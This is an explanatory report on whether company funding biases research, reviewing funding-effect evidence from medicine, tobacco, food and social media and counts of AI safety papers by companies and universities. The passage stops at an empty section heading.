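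This is a good answer, but it means the harm comes from the imbalance, not from the research on exercise. If other scientists had studied sugary drinks just as thoroughly and the public had heard about both, Coca-Cola's money would have added to knowledge. The imbalance can still be harmful. Bramoullé, Figuieres and Preti built an economic model of this kind of funding, with the tobacco industry's support for research on heredity and nutrition in mind. They found that companies can have strong reasons to influence what scientists study, and that society can end up much worse off, even when the research itself is unbiased.

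A company can also distract people with remedies, as tobacco companies did with cigarette filters. O'Connor and Freeborn note that this kind of distraction usually requires false or exaggerated claims, because a remedy that worked would need no propaganda. By the same reasoning, AI companies' research on safeguards is a distraction only if the safeguards work less well than the companies suggest.

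### Technology companies and their data

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that both processes are already at work in research on technology. Their main example of selection is Meta's collaboration with academics to study the 2020 election. The two academics who led it already had ties to Meta and could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier project with the company. Access to so much data helps researchers publish in leading journals. Some then become editors and reviewers, which gives them influence over independent work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not accuse these researchers of misconduct.

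Their examples of distraction are studies that direct attention to users and away from the design of the platforms. A Facebook study concluded that users were more responsible for polarisation than its algorithm was, and several companies supported research on prompts that discourage people from sharing falsehoods. Such work may be sound and useful even if it distracts. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) later found a pattern consistent with this, in which industry ties were more common in work on people who share misinformation than in work on how platforms operate.

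Technology companies can also withhold data from researchers, a power that the simulations leave out. Holman and Bruner's simulated company can pay for additional trials, but it cannot stop anyone from running their own. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. The data that platforms do share mostly describe users, not algorithms, so even researchers who take no company money end up studying users.

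Restricted data can also prevent careful researchers from finding a harm. In one project, Meta is giving four laboratories data about teenage users but does not let them ask what content those teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The four laboratories could miss this pattern even if their work were flawless. Outsiders who study AI without access to unreleased models or training data are in a similar position.

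A company can change the thing that researchers are measuring. During the 2020 election study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on its platforms. The researchers' papers did not mention the measures when they were published, so reviewers could not allow for them.

These examples show that the processes can occur outside medicine, but not how common they are. Most concern social media, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose them to support an argument. The researchers had no access to the companies' own records of why they chose particular partners.

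### Other funders select researchers too

Defenders of company research can reply that every funder chooses which research to support. *Study: Scientists Criticize Attempts to Steer Research*, a bulletin from the Canadian Association of University Teachers, describes a British study in which scientists felt that government priorities such as obesity and terrorism dominated research "too much". Foundations also have priorities, and two of them supported Bak-Coleman and colleagues' own paper. Universities reward people who publish a lot, and in Holman and Bruner's simulation this is enough to mislead scientists even when no company is involved. O'Connor and Freeborn accept that scientists' values and journalists' choices can also distort the public's understanding of a problem.

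Holman and Bruner's funding rule would work the same way for a charity as for a company, so avoiding company money does not make a field neutral. A foundation that worries about catastrophe from AI could, with good intentions, favour researchers whose methods tend to find danger.

Company money may still be harmful. Biases from different funders can partly cancel out, as may have happened in nutrition, where the sugar industry paid for research on fat while egg and dairy groups paid for research on sugar. But AI companies, although they compete, all benefit if the public believes that companies can build advanced AI safely, so their money is likely to bias research on that question in the same direction.

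Financial interests also have a worse record than nonfinancial ones. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that substantial evidence shows systematic bias from commercial sponsorship in medicine, and that treating every interest as a conflict makes the problem harder to manage. Companies can also outspend other funders. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while US federal grants for misinformation research totaled $267 million over four years. Most of Meta's spending presumably had nothing to do with the social effects of its products, but 1% of it would exceed the federal total.

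### From possibility to frequency

The simulations show that honest research can add up to a misleading literature, but not how often it does. The modellers chose the size of the grants and the differences between methods instead of measuring them in a real field. The simulated scientists also never change their own method or criticise anyone else's. Real scientists do both, and company-funded heart specialists helped lead the trial that exposed the dangerous drugs.

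Changing the assumptions can make the damage smaller. In *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, Schöppl considers the earlier models too simple and simulates 30 scientists who exchange arguments about several related pieces of evidence. When company influence steered a quarter of them towards uninformative questions, the group made larger errors and disagreed more, but it largely recovered as the others kept investigating. The harm was greater when that quarter published only true results that supported the wrong conclusion, which roughly doubled the group's average error for much of the simulation.

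The recovery depends on a fixed amount of evidence, which the group eventually finds. In Holman and Bruner's model, by contrast, scientists can keep producing misleading trials indefinitely. Real research probably lies somewhere in between. Schöppl meant to test whether industry influence is a plausible threat, not to estimate its size.

Detecting selection in a real field would require records of which methods researchers used before a company funded them, how much more they published afterwards, and whom they trained. Checking one researcher's papers for errors would not reveal it. Comparing sponsored studies with independent ones, as is possible in medicine, would at least show whether their conclusions differ.

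## What studies of medicine, tobacco and food found about sponsored research

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have published hundreds of studies comparing company-funded medical research with other research, and much of the suspicion about AI companies' research comes from their findings. Company-funded studies tend to favour the company, which is known as the funding effect. But the effect varies a lot in size, and some comparisons found none.

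Medicine suits this kind of comparison. Most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them, and trials in one area of medicine are often similar enough for statisticians to combine their results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

### How to read the numbers

Researchers usually express the funding effect as a ratio. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results (75%), compared with one of the 23 that declared no industry sponsor (about 4%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a risk ratio of 17.25.

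The same data give an odds ratio of 66, because the odds of a favourable result were three to one for the sponsored reviews and one to 22 for the others. Both ratios are correct, but only the risk ratio measures how many times as likely a favourable result was. When a finding is common, the odds ratio can be many times larger than the risk ratio.

With only four sponsored reviews, neither figure is precise. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.3 to 127. The whole interval is above 1, the ratio that would mean no difference. An interval that included 1 would leave open the possibility that sponsorship had no effect.

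### Effects on results

The main summary for medicine is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues last updated in 2017. It combines 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials. Company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the independent studies of a drug were favourable, about 64% of the sponsored ones would be.

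An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003), reported an odds ratio of 4.05. An odds ratio can look much larger than the risk ratio for the same effect. If half of the independent studies were favourable, an odds ratio of 4.05 would mean that 80% of the sponsored ones were, which is a risk ratio of 1.6.

AI safety research is mostly about harm, and the medical evidence on harms is much weaker. Cochrane describes sponsored and independent studies as having similar results on harms, with a risk ratio of 1.37. But this estimate comes from only four papers, and its confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is compatible with a large bias in either direction. Cochrane rates the evidence as very low quality.

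A result that favours a sponsor may be unbiased, because companies may pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect to work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 364 of 409 industry-sponsored trials favoured the sponsor, but that figure alone does not show how many would have done so under another funder. Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues warn in *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials* that studies of funding often do not rule out other differences between trials.

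In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom dealt with much of this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them, but it did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's advantage over the alternatives was on average 49% larger when its own manufacturer was involved.

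Part of that difference comes from trials in which rival companies each had an interest in a different drug. When Oostrom looked only at drug pairs that had also been tested in trials with no company involved, the effect was 39%. That figure is more relevant to anyone choosing between a company's findings and an independent researcher's. The effect for antipsychotics alone was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the sample was small.

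Other comparisons found a difference only for some kinds of trial. In *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017) examined a different set of 509 trials from three leading medical journals. They calculated how much better patients did on the new treatment than on the alternative, again as an odds ratio, and got 1.92 for company-funded trials and 1.32 for nonprofit-funded ones. When they left out drug trials, the figures were almost equal, at 1.44 and 1.38. Among drug trials that measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival, the difference was not statistically significant either. Most of the gap came from drug trials that used indirect measures, such as laboratory tests.

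The evidence on food is thinner. Chartres, Fabbri and Bero, in *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016), searched 775 reports and found only 12 that compared industry-sponsored nutrition studies with others. Two of these tested whether sponsorship made a statistically significant result more likely, and neither found that it did. Chartres gives their results in *Reducing Bias in Public Health Guidelines* (2019). In trials of probiotics and similar products, 20.6% of the outcomes in sponsored studies were favourable, compared with 16.7% in the others. In trials of calcium supplements for children, nearly every study found a benefit, so sponsored and other studies could hardly differ.

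A third report, on soft drinks, did find a difference between industry-sponsored studies and others. On a scale where zero means no effect, the drinks' reported effect on how much people ate and drank was 0.05 in industry-sponsored studies and 0.23 in the others. For body weight, it was 0.02 and 0.10. However, the difference was not significant among randomised trials, which leave researchers less room for choice than observational studies do.

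### Effects on conclusions

Sponsorship can affect a study's results (its data) or its conclusions (what its authors say the data mean). In Cochrane's review, sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as others, a figure that *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning trials, still relies on. The ratio for favourable results was only slightly lower, at 1.27, so most of the favourable conclusions probably followed from favourable data. But in the six papers that compared conclusions with results, the two agreed less often in sponsored studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98).

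The most famous figure in this field describes only the conclusions of review articles. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of the research, published between 1980 and 1995. The reviewers could all draw on much the same published studies. *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, in the BMJ, reported that reviewers with ties to the tobacco industry were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking was harmless.

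That figure is almost certainly an odds ratio. If 93% of the industry-linked articles and 13% of the others had called passive smoking harmless, the odds ratio would be about 89, but the first share would be only about seven times the second. A sevenfold difference would still be far larger than any found in drug trials. Tobacco companies could have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, so the difference does not prove that money changed anyone's mind. The BMJ noted that three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them, so readers often could not take the funding into account.

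The pattern is much weaker in the conclusions of nutrition studies. Across eight reports covering 340 studies, *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* gives a risk ratio of 1.31, close to the medical figure, but the confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.72 just includes no difference. Without two reports that covered only review articles, the ratio fell to 1.11. Another report examined authors' own conflicts of interest in research on genetically modified food. All 41 studies by authors with a conflict reached favourable conclusions, as did 39 of the 51 by authors without one. The difference is statistically clear.

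### How sponsored studies come out favourably

Careless work does not seem to explain the funding effect. Cochrane found that sponsored trials were as good as others on most standard measures of quality, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment). None of the 13 studies of research methods in Lexchin and colleagues' review found industry-funded work to be of lower quality, nor did any of the five in the nutrition review. Checking only whether a trial was well run would therefore miss most of the funding effect. The AI examples below are analogies, and nobody has measured how often they occur.

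A sponsor can make its product look better by testing it against a weak alternative. Oostrom found that companies tended to test their drugs against worse competitors. The 49% does not include this effect, because it comes from comparing trials of the same drugs. The choice of patients can also affect the result. An independent review found that the herb St John's wort helped people with mild to moderate depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then funded a trial in which the herb did not work for major depression. Critics objected that the patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's keenest supporters did not expect it to help them. An AI company could similarly compare a new model with an outdated competitor, or pick a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) on which its model does well.

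Unpublished trials probably matter most, at least for psychiatric drugs. Oostrom found that trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, and that this link was much weaker for drugs without a sponsor. Adding 77 unpublished trials reduced the funding effect by 20%. Presumably many more were never found, and allowing for them could remove between 50% and 90% of the effect, though these rough estimates rest on strong assumptions. The effect was also smaller after leading journals began requiring trials to be registered in advance. The AI equivalent is an internal evaluation that the company never releases. Outsiders usually don't know how many evaluations a company has run, so they can't estimate what is missing.

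Researchers can also choose which outcomes to measure or report. In the heart drug disaster, funded researchers counted irregular heartbeats instead of deaths. Indirect measures like this are common regardless of who funds the trial. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (2007), by Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, found that 189 of 192 trials comparing cholesterol-lowering statins with other drugs relied on them. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found that company-funded trials used indirect measures about as often as nonprofit trials, but found much larger effects when they did. Researchers can also leave out unwelcome outcomes after a trial, but Cochrane found no difference in this between sponsored and independent studies. For AI, an indirect measure might be how often a model refuses dangerous requests in a test, when what matters is whether it helps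 anyone cause harm.

Finally, authors can describe an ordinary result in flattering words, as the mismatch between results and conclusions in sponsored trials suggests. In a mild example from AI, Anthropic sounded more certain in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research.

### Why the findings may not carry over to AI

Critics have compared technology companies with tobacco companies, but nobody can simply apply the figures from tobacco or medicine to AI. No study seems to have systematically compared company and independent results on the same AI safety question.

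*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) comes fairly close to comparing companies' findings with outsiders'. It sorts evaluations by who carried them out, but it examines what they cover rather than what they find. Of 248 sources published after a model's release, 211 were entirely by third parties and 17 were entirely by developers testing their own models. In the other 20, developers reported results for both their own models and other companies'. Researchers might use sources like these 20 for a version of Oostrom's comparison, checking whether a model ranks higher in its own maker's tests than in a rival's tests of the same models.

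Individual cases are hard to interpret. For example, METR partly disagreed with Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment, but it was reviewing the company's own report rather than testing the same question separately.

AI safety also has no equivalent of the standard drug trial. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports on chemical and biological risks with a proposed reporting standard. The developers gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and their reports were weak on example questions and on how they had got the best performance out of the model. Two companies could run quite different tests using the same benchmark, so if their results differed, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was their funding or how they ran the tests.

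Repeated tests of the same question are also rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one developer because its safety policy did not explicitly commit to having anyone replicate its evaluations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that outsiders need access to the models and the developer's permission to do this. They also have little time. Researchers could keep comparing Effexor with Prozac for well over a decade because the drugs stayed the same, but Anthropic released new versions of its September 2026 models in November.

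Even with enough repeated tests, a difference between company and independent results would not show which side was right. Later evidence settled that question for passive smoking. Nobody yet knows how dangerous advanced AI will be, and independent researchers may have funders who expect the worst.

It is also harder to say which results an AI company would want. A drug company wants its drug to work and to have few side effects, so researchers can decide what counts as favourable before they look at any trials. An AI company usually gains if people think its models are safe, but a finding that a model is dangerously capable may also impress investors, or strengthen the case for rules that the company can meet more easily than its competitors. Two careful people counting favourable results could disagree about how to classify Anthropic's decision to raise its own risk rating.

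## What publication records show about company funding and research topics

Several groups have counted AI papers by funder, author and topic. These counts can show how common company money is and whether company researchers study different risks from university researchers, but they cannot show whether the money changes results.

### Company money in AI papers

Estimates of how common company money is depend on what counts as a tie. The narrowest measure counts only papers that name a company in their acknowledgements. Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, which covered about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They took funders' names from Scopus, a large publication database, and counted any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit as a company. Fewer than 2% of papers acknowledged company money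 before 2015. The share reached 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and nonprofits supported about half of the papers.

Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that companies now rely less on conferences, so the fall after 2020 may not mean that companies lost interest in research. As examples, they cite Meta's report on its LLaMA model and OpenAI's on GPT-4, neither of which went through a conference.

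Acknowledgements also miss a lot of funding. Authors forget or omit funders, and Scopus records some incorrectly. Free computing time and access to models may go unmentioned. Google employees have little reason to list their salaries as funding, so a paper written entirely inside a company can look unfunded.

In their 2026 study of social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated how much company funding goes unrecorded by using the CVs of journal editors who publicly list their grants. Only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor showed up in published acknowledgements or in the companies' own lists of awards. The undercount of papers is probably smaller, since one recorded tie is enough to flag a paper as linked to a company, but counts based on acknowledgements could still be far too low.

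Counting authors' affiliations gives a much higher figure. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the share of language research with company affiliations peaked at 36% in 2022. Both studies cover two conferences, ACL and EMNLP. Gnewuch and colleagues found that 11% of the language papers there acknowledged company money, while Bosten and Kleinberg found a company author on 32% of ACL papers and 35% of EMNLP papers. The longer period covered by Bosten and Kleinberg cannot explain the gap, because company authors were rarer in most of the earlier years.

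Affiliations have weaknesses too. Bosten and Kleinberg used a program to search authors' affiliations for brand names and abbreviations such as "Ltd". The program would count a paper with one company author and ten university authors, but not a paper by a professor who had a large company grant and no company post. The results also depend on the details of the search. Aitken and colleagues quote an earlier count that found company affiliations on 13.3% of papers in the same archive in 2022, little more than a third of Bosten and Kleinberg's figure for that year. When they checked 100 EMNLP papers from 2022 by hand, they found company authors on 44.

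Company and university research also overlap. Of the 16,226 papers with a company author in Bosten and Kleinberg's sample, only 1,574 had no author from anywhere else. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that, among AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review), company and university authors wrote together less than half as often as they would if they chose partners at random. These findings can both be true because most university papers have no company author, even if most company papers have a university one. The preprint figure rose noticeably when the researchers estimated where authors with no listed affiliation worked.

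### The Grey Hoodie study

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) used a still broader measure that covers a researcher's whole career. (The title refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists.) They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

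Of the 33 AI ethics professors whose funding they could establish, 19 (58%) had received direct funding from these companies and 32 (97%) had some financial tie. These percentages are easy to misquote. They leave out 16 professors who had not published enough information, and as shares of all 49 the figures are 39% and 65%. The count of financial ties also includes company money for a professor's graduate studies and any past work for a company, even an internship.

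Both percentages cover a professor's career up to 2020, so a grant from 15 years earlier counts as much as a current one. "AI ethics faculty" means anyone with at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015. Depending on the 16 missing professors, the true share with direct funding could be from 39% to 71%, and the share with any tie from 65% to 98%.

Among all the AI professors whose funding was known, 48 of 83 (58%) had received direct company funding, the same share as among those who wrote about ethics. So there is no sign in the data that companies singled out people who write about ethics. Companies seem to have funded AI professors in general, some of whom also wrote about ethics.

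Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 position papers on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with a company tie. Gnewuch and colleagues later described this as 59% of papers on the subject in "top AI journals", which suggests a much larger sample and a different kind of journal.

Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies set out to manipulate universities, and say they could not prove it without the kind of internal documents that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release. They chose the tobacco comparison partly to provoke a reaction, because colleagues who read early drafts had trouble seeing how funding could affect research at all. They also quote Google making much the same argument in 2017, when it questioned a campaign group's reports on Google's academic funding because Oracle, which was in a dispute with Google, had paid for the group's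 work.

### Citations and insularity

Company-funded papers are cited more than others. Gnewuch and colleagues found a median of 86 citations for papers with company funding, 44 for papers with only public or nonprofit funding, and 10 for papers with no acknowledged funding. If company research leans towards some topics, the extra attention would help spread those topics.

However, the type of funding only weakly predicts how often any one paper is cited. The correlation between the two was 0.133. Gnewuch and colleagues take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the usual method is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2%. Companies also publish software and models, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch, that other researchers have to cite when they use them, and they can afford to fund researchers who are already well known.

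Earlier studies disagreed about whether company papers were cited more. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, describe one that found no significant advantage in 15,000 conference articles from 2004 to 2016. Their analysis covered more recent papers and many more journals and conferences, and found that papers with a company author had significantly more citations and online attention. The advantage may have grown as AI came to need more computing power.

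Gnewuch and colleagues also describe company-funded research as increasingly insular, meaning that it mostly draws on other company-funded research, but their evidence is thin. The share of company-funded papers' citations that went to other company-funded papers was two percentage points above the average for all types of funding. The equivalent excess was larger for publicly funded papers and for unfunded papers. Because company-funded papers make up only a tenth of the total, their two-point excess may be proportionally larger. Company-funded research could therefore still be somewhat inward-looking, but these numbers don't clearly show that it is more insular than the rest of the field.

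### Safety topics at companies and universities

Unlike these studies, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) separates safety research from the rest of AI research. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington).

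A two-step filter picked out the safety papers. A search of titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "alignment" removed about half the papers. A language model then checked whether the rest concerned safety or reliability, which left 1,178 papers, 795 with university authors and 383 with company authors. The model also sorted these papers into eight topics.

Because many papers have authors from several institutions, Strauss and colleagues split the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. By this count, the universities produced 438 safety papers and the companies 255.

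Safety research made up 16% of companies' published papers, compared with 12% of universities', though the two groups differed in which safety problems they studied. The higher share makes it hard to argue that commercial pressure has driven companies away from safety research in general.

Company papers increasingly concentrate on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Company interest in ethics and bias has faded, and Strauss and colleagues write that only academic researchers now give the subject attention. One example is checking whether a model ranks job applicants differently by race or gender for no good reason. Companies also published little on policy, and neither companies nor academics had published much on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, by the time the sample ended. Google DeepMind stood out for its work on privacy and security, which matters to a company that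 sells cloud computing.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted by topic 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there. Of the papers, 39% were about making better use of human feedback, and 24% were about explaining what happens inside a model. One paper was about deliberately creating a misaligned model in order to study it. They found none on keeping an untrustworthy model under control or specifically on safety when several AI systems interact.

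Training on human feedback is an example of research that helps with both safety and sales. In the standard method, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers invented this as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful. Delaney and colleagues considered whether each type of research would improve a company's products, protect its reputation or help it comply with regulation. They expected companies to keep neglecting three areas with few or no papers: deliberately misaligned models, interacting AI systems and new kinds of AI that are safe by design.

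That prediction was made in 2024, and company research may have changed direction since. The count includes only 80 papers, so one more or one fewer noticeably changes the figures for the smaller topics. Delaney and colleagues corrected their first version after finding that an error in their code had left out relevant papers. They did not compare companies with universities, so their figures cannot show whether these gaps are specific to companies.

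Earlier research on AI as a whole suggests that the division of labour between companies and universities is not new. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that company papers were over-represented in recommendation systems, advertising and computer hardware, while universities did relatively more on medicine and on legal and ethical questions. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) reports that most AI companies did little or no research on the ethical, social and legal aspects of AI, and that the industry's research on these aspects was narrower in scope. But Hagendorff and Meding found no significant difference in how often company and academic papers used terms about social impact, so the result depends partly on what researchers measure.

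### Risks that appear after release

Strauss and colleagues were most worried about harms that emerge once people use a model. They searched all the generative AI papers for keywords related to eight such subjects and found them in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. These are shares of all generative AI research, so they don't show how much of the safety research covers these subjects.

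The gap between 4% and 6% also varies by subject. The table shows the number of papers on each subject, with credit split between institutions, and the rate per thousand generative AI papers. The rates are based on the study's totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
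| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Universities published at a clearly higher rate than companies on medicine, misinformation and finance. On the other five subjects combined, companies published at a slightly higher rate, mainly because they wrote about accuracy twice as often. Commercial interest could explain that, since customers dislike a chatbot that makes things up. Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for the gap in medicine, which is a large market. A simpler one is that many universities have medical schools and hospitals.

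The pattern in misinformation research fits the critics' account better. Research on how a company's product helps people send spam or spread falsehoods could embarrass the company, and universities studied this almost three times as often as companies did. The company rate is imprecise, though, because it is based on only eight papers.

Some risks received very little attention from anyone. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on the risk that users become addicted to a chatbot or form a relationship with it, although families were already suing Character.AI, a maker of AI companions, over harm to teenagers. They found only four papers on the filters and moderation systems that companies put around their models. Universities gave persuasion and flattery no more attention than companies did, so company money cannot fully explain these gaps. Outsiders lack the records of real conversations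 needed to study such effects. Companies have the records, but publishing what they find could expose them to lawsuits.

The method has several weaknesses. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and the medical search used only terms such as "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance". The language model labelled papers using only their titles and abstracts, and Strauss and colleagues do not report how often human readers agreed with its labels. The model could assign each paper only one topic, so it put some well-known papers on flattery under alignment.

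The distinction between research before and after release is also unclear. Strauss and colleagues treat testing and evaluation as mostly work done before release, but the two language models they used as a check classified between 15% and 35% of these papers as dealing substantially with systems already in use. That share was about the same for companies and universities.

The citation totals are less reliable than the topic counts. Strauss and colleagues count about 78 citations per company paper and 22 per university paper, but they note that their data omit the citations of one OpenAI paper, which has about 13,000. OpenAI's other papers had under 18,000 in total. The omission understates the companies' lead, but it shows how much such totals depend on a few papers.

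A more basic problem is that the university group also receives company money. Berkeley, MIT and Stanford were also in the Grey Hoodie study, which found that most of the computer science professors with known funding had received some from technology companies. Strauss and colleagues therefore compared company employees with academics who often had company grants, rather than with academics who had no company funding. If grants influence what academics study, the effect of company money could be larger than the comparison suggests.

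Strauss and colleagues work for a project that advocates more disclosure by AI companies and is funded by three foundations. Their paper recommends giving outside researchers access to company data. Their counts are still useful, but they chose which eight subjects to call high-risk. Someone more worried about AI escaping human control would have chosen a different list, on which companies might have compared favorably.

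### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Social media research has a way to measure how often authors leave out their ties, which AI safety research mostly lacks. Many of the best-known social media papers appear in journals that tell authors how many years of past ties to report. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the organisation behind the main language conferences does not require a conflict-of-interest statement from authors, so an author who leaves out a tie there is less likely to be breaking a rule.

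Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They looked for authors who had worked for or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or had written a paper with their employees. A tie was disclosable if it fell within the journal's time limit, which ranged from three years at *Nature* to five at *Science*.

The study found disclosable ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader who checked the affiliations, acknowledgements and funding statements could have identified a tie from only 20% of them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. The most common kind was past collaboration, and some authors may not have thought a joint paper with a Microsoft researcher needed reporting. But authors were about as likely to leave out funding or employment, so confusion about collaboration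 does not explain the missing disclosures.

Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a company tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. Almost all authors with six or more papers in these journals had a tie. It is unclear whether company support helped these people become prominent or companies sought out people who already were.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimated that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This figure is much less certain than the 49%. They had direct evidence of author or editor ties for 194 papers, or 66%. Journals rarely name reviewers, so the rest of the estimate is based on 82 reviewers of 49 papers who agreed to be named. About 30% of them had recent ties. The researchers assumed that every other paper had two reviewers and that anonymous reviewers had ties at the same rate, so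 roughly half of all pairs would include someone with a tie. Reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't, and a reviewer who received a Google grant four years ago was not necessarily lenient toward a paper about X.

The pattern of topics partly resembles the one in AI safety. Bak-Coleman and colleagues grouped the papers into five clusters by the sources they cited. If ties were unrelated to topic, about half the papers in each cluster should have had one. That was roughly true of research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. Ties were more common than expected in research on people who share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms work. That last kind of research is probably the most likely to find fault with a company's product.

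This evidence is relevant to AI because Meta, Google and Microsoft also build AI models, and because researchers in both fields need data that only companies hold. But much AI safety research comes from company employees who state their employer on the first page, so hidden ties may be less of a problem than open ones. AI researchers can download some models and experiment on them without permission, which nobody can do with Facebook. AI companies also publish a good deal about dangers in their own models, whereas social media companies have been accused of steering attention towards users. Because of these differences, the 49% should not be read as an estimate for AI safety.

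Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe their own ties to technology companies in detail. Two of them belong to a university centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft, and one was named on a Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money. They withheld their data because it would identify individual researchers, so others cannot easily check their classifications.

### Why the topics differ

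Across the studies, researchers who work in companies or have company ties study a somewhat different mix of topics from other researchers, but the studies do not establish why. Company money may change what researchers choose to study, if they learn which kinds of proposals get funded. Or, as in industrial selection, companies may hire and fund people who already work on topics that suit the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell these two explanations apart.

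Companies may also focus on alignment for reasons that have little to do with pay. They have the computing power and unreleased models that alignment research often needs, while universities have lawyers, doctors and social scientists. Strauss and colleagues also blame a belief, common among founders and staff at some AI companies, that the gravest danger is a future system that escapes human control. People who believe this would concentrate on alignment even if they owned no shares. Strauss and colleagues think this focus is misplaced, but counting papers cannot settle which risks matter most.

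Publication records also leave out companies' unpublished research. A company may study addiction or misinformation closely and publish nothing because the findings are embarrassing or would help competitors or attackers, or because nobody found time to write them up. The company would then have changed what the public can read without changing what its researchers study. Delaney and colleagues looked at companies' incentives partly to account for unpublished work.

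Separating these explanations requires following the same people over time. If company money changes researchers, their topics should shift after they take a grant or a job, but if companies choose researchers who already suit them, the difference should be visible beforehand. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing authors' work before and after they join a company.

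## What happens to researchers' output when they join companies

Publication counts show that company and university researchers study somewhat different things, but they don't show whether working at a company causes the difference. In 2026, two teams of economists got better evidence about the effect of joining a company by following the same researchers before and after they joined. Both teams found that the researchers published far fewer papers afterwards. Neither team examined whether the researchers' conclusions changed, so the findings are only indirect evidence of whether readers can trust what company researchers publish.

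### How the comparison works

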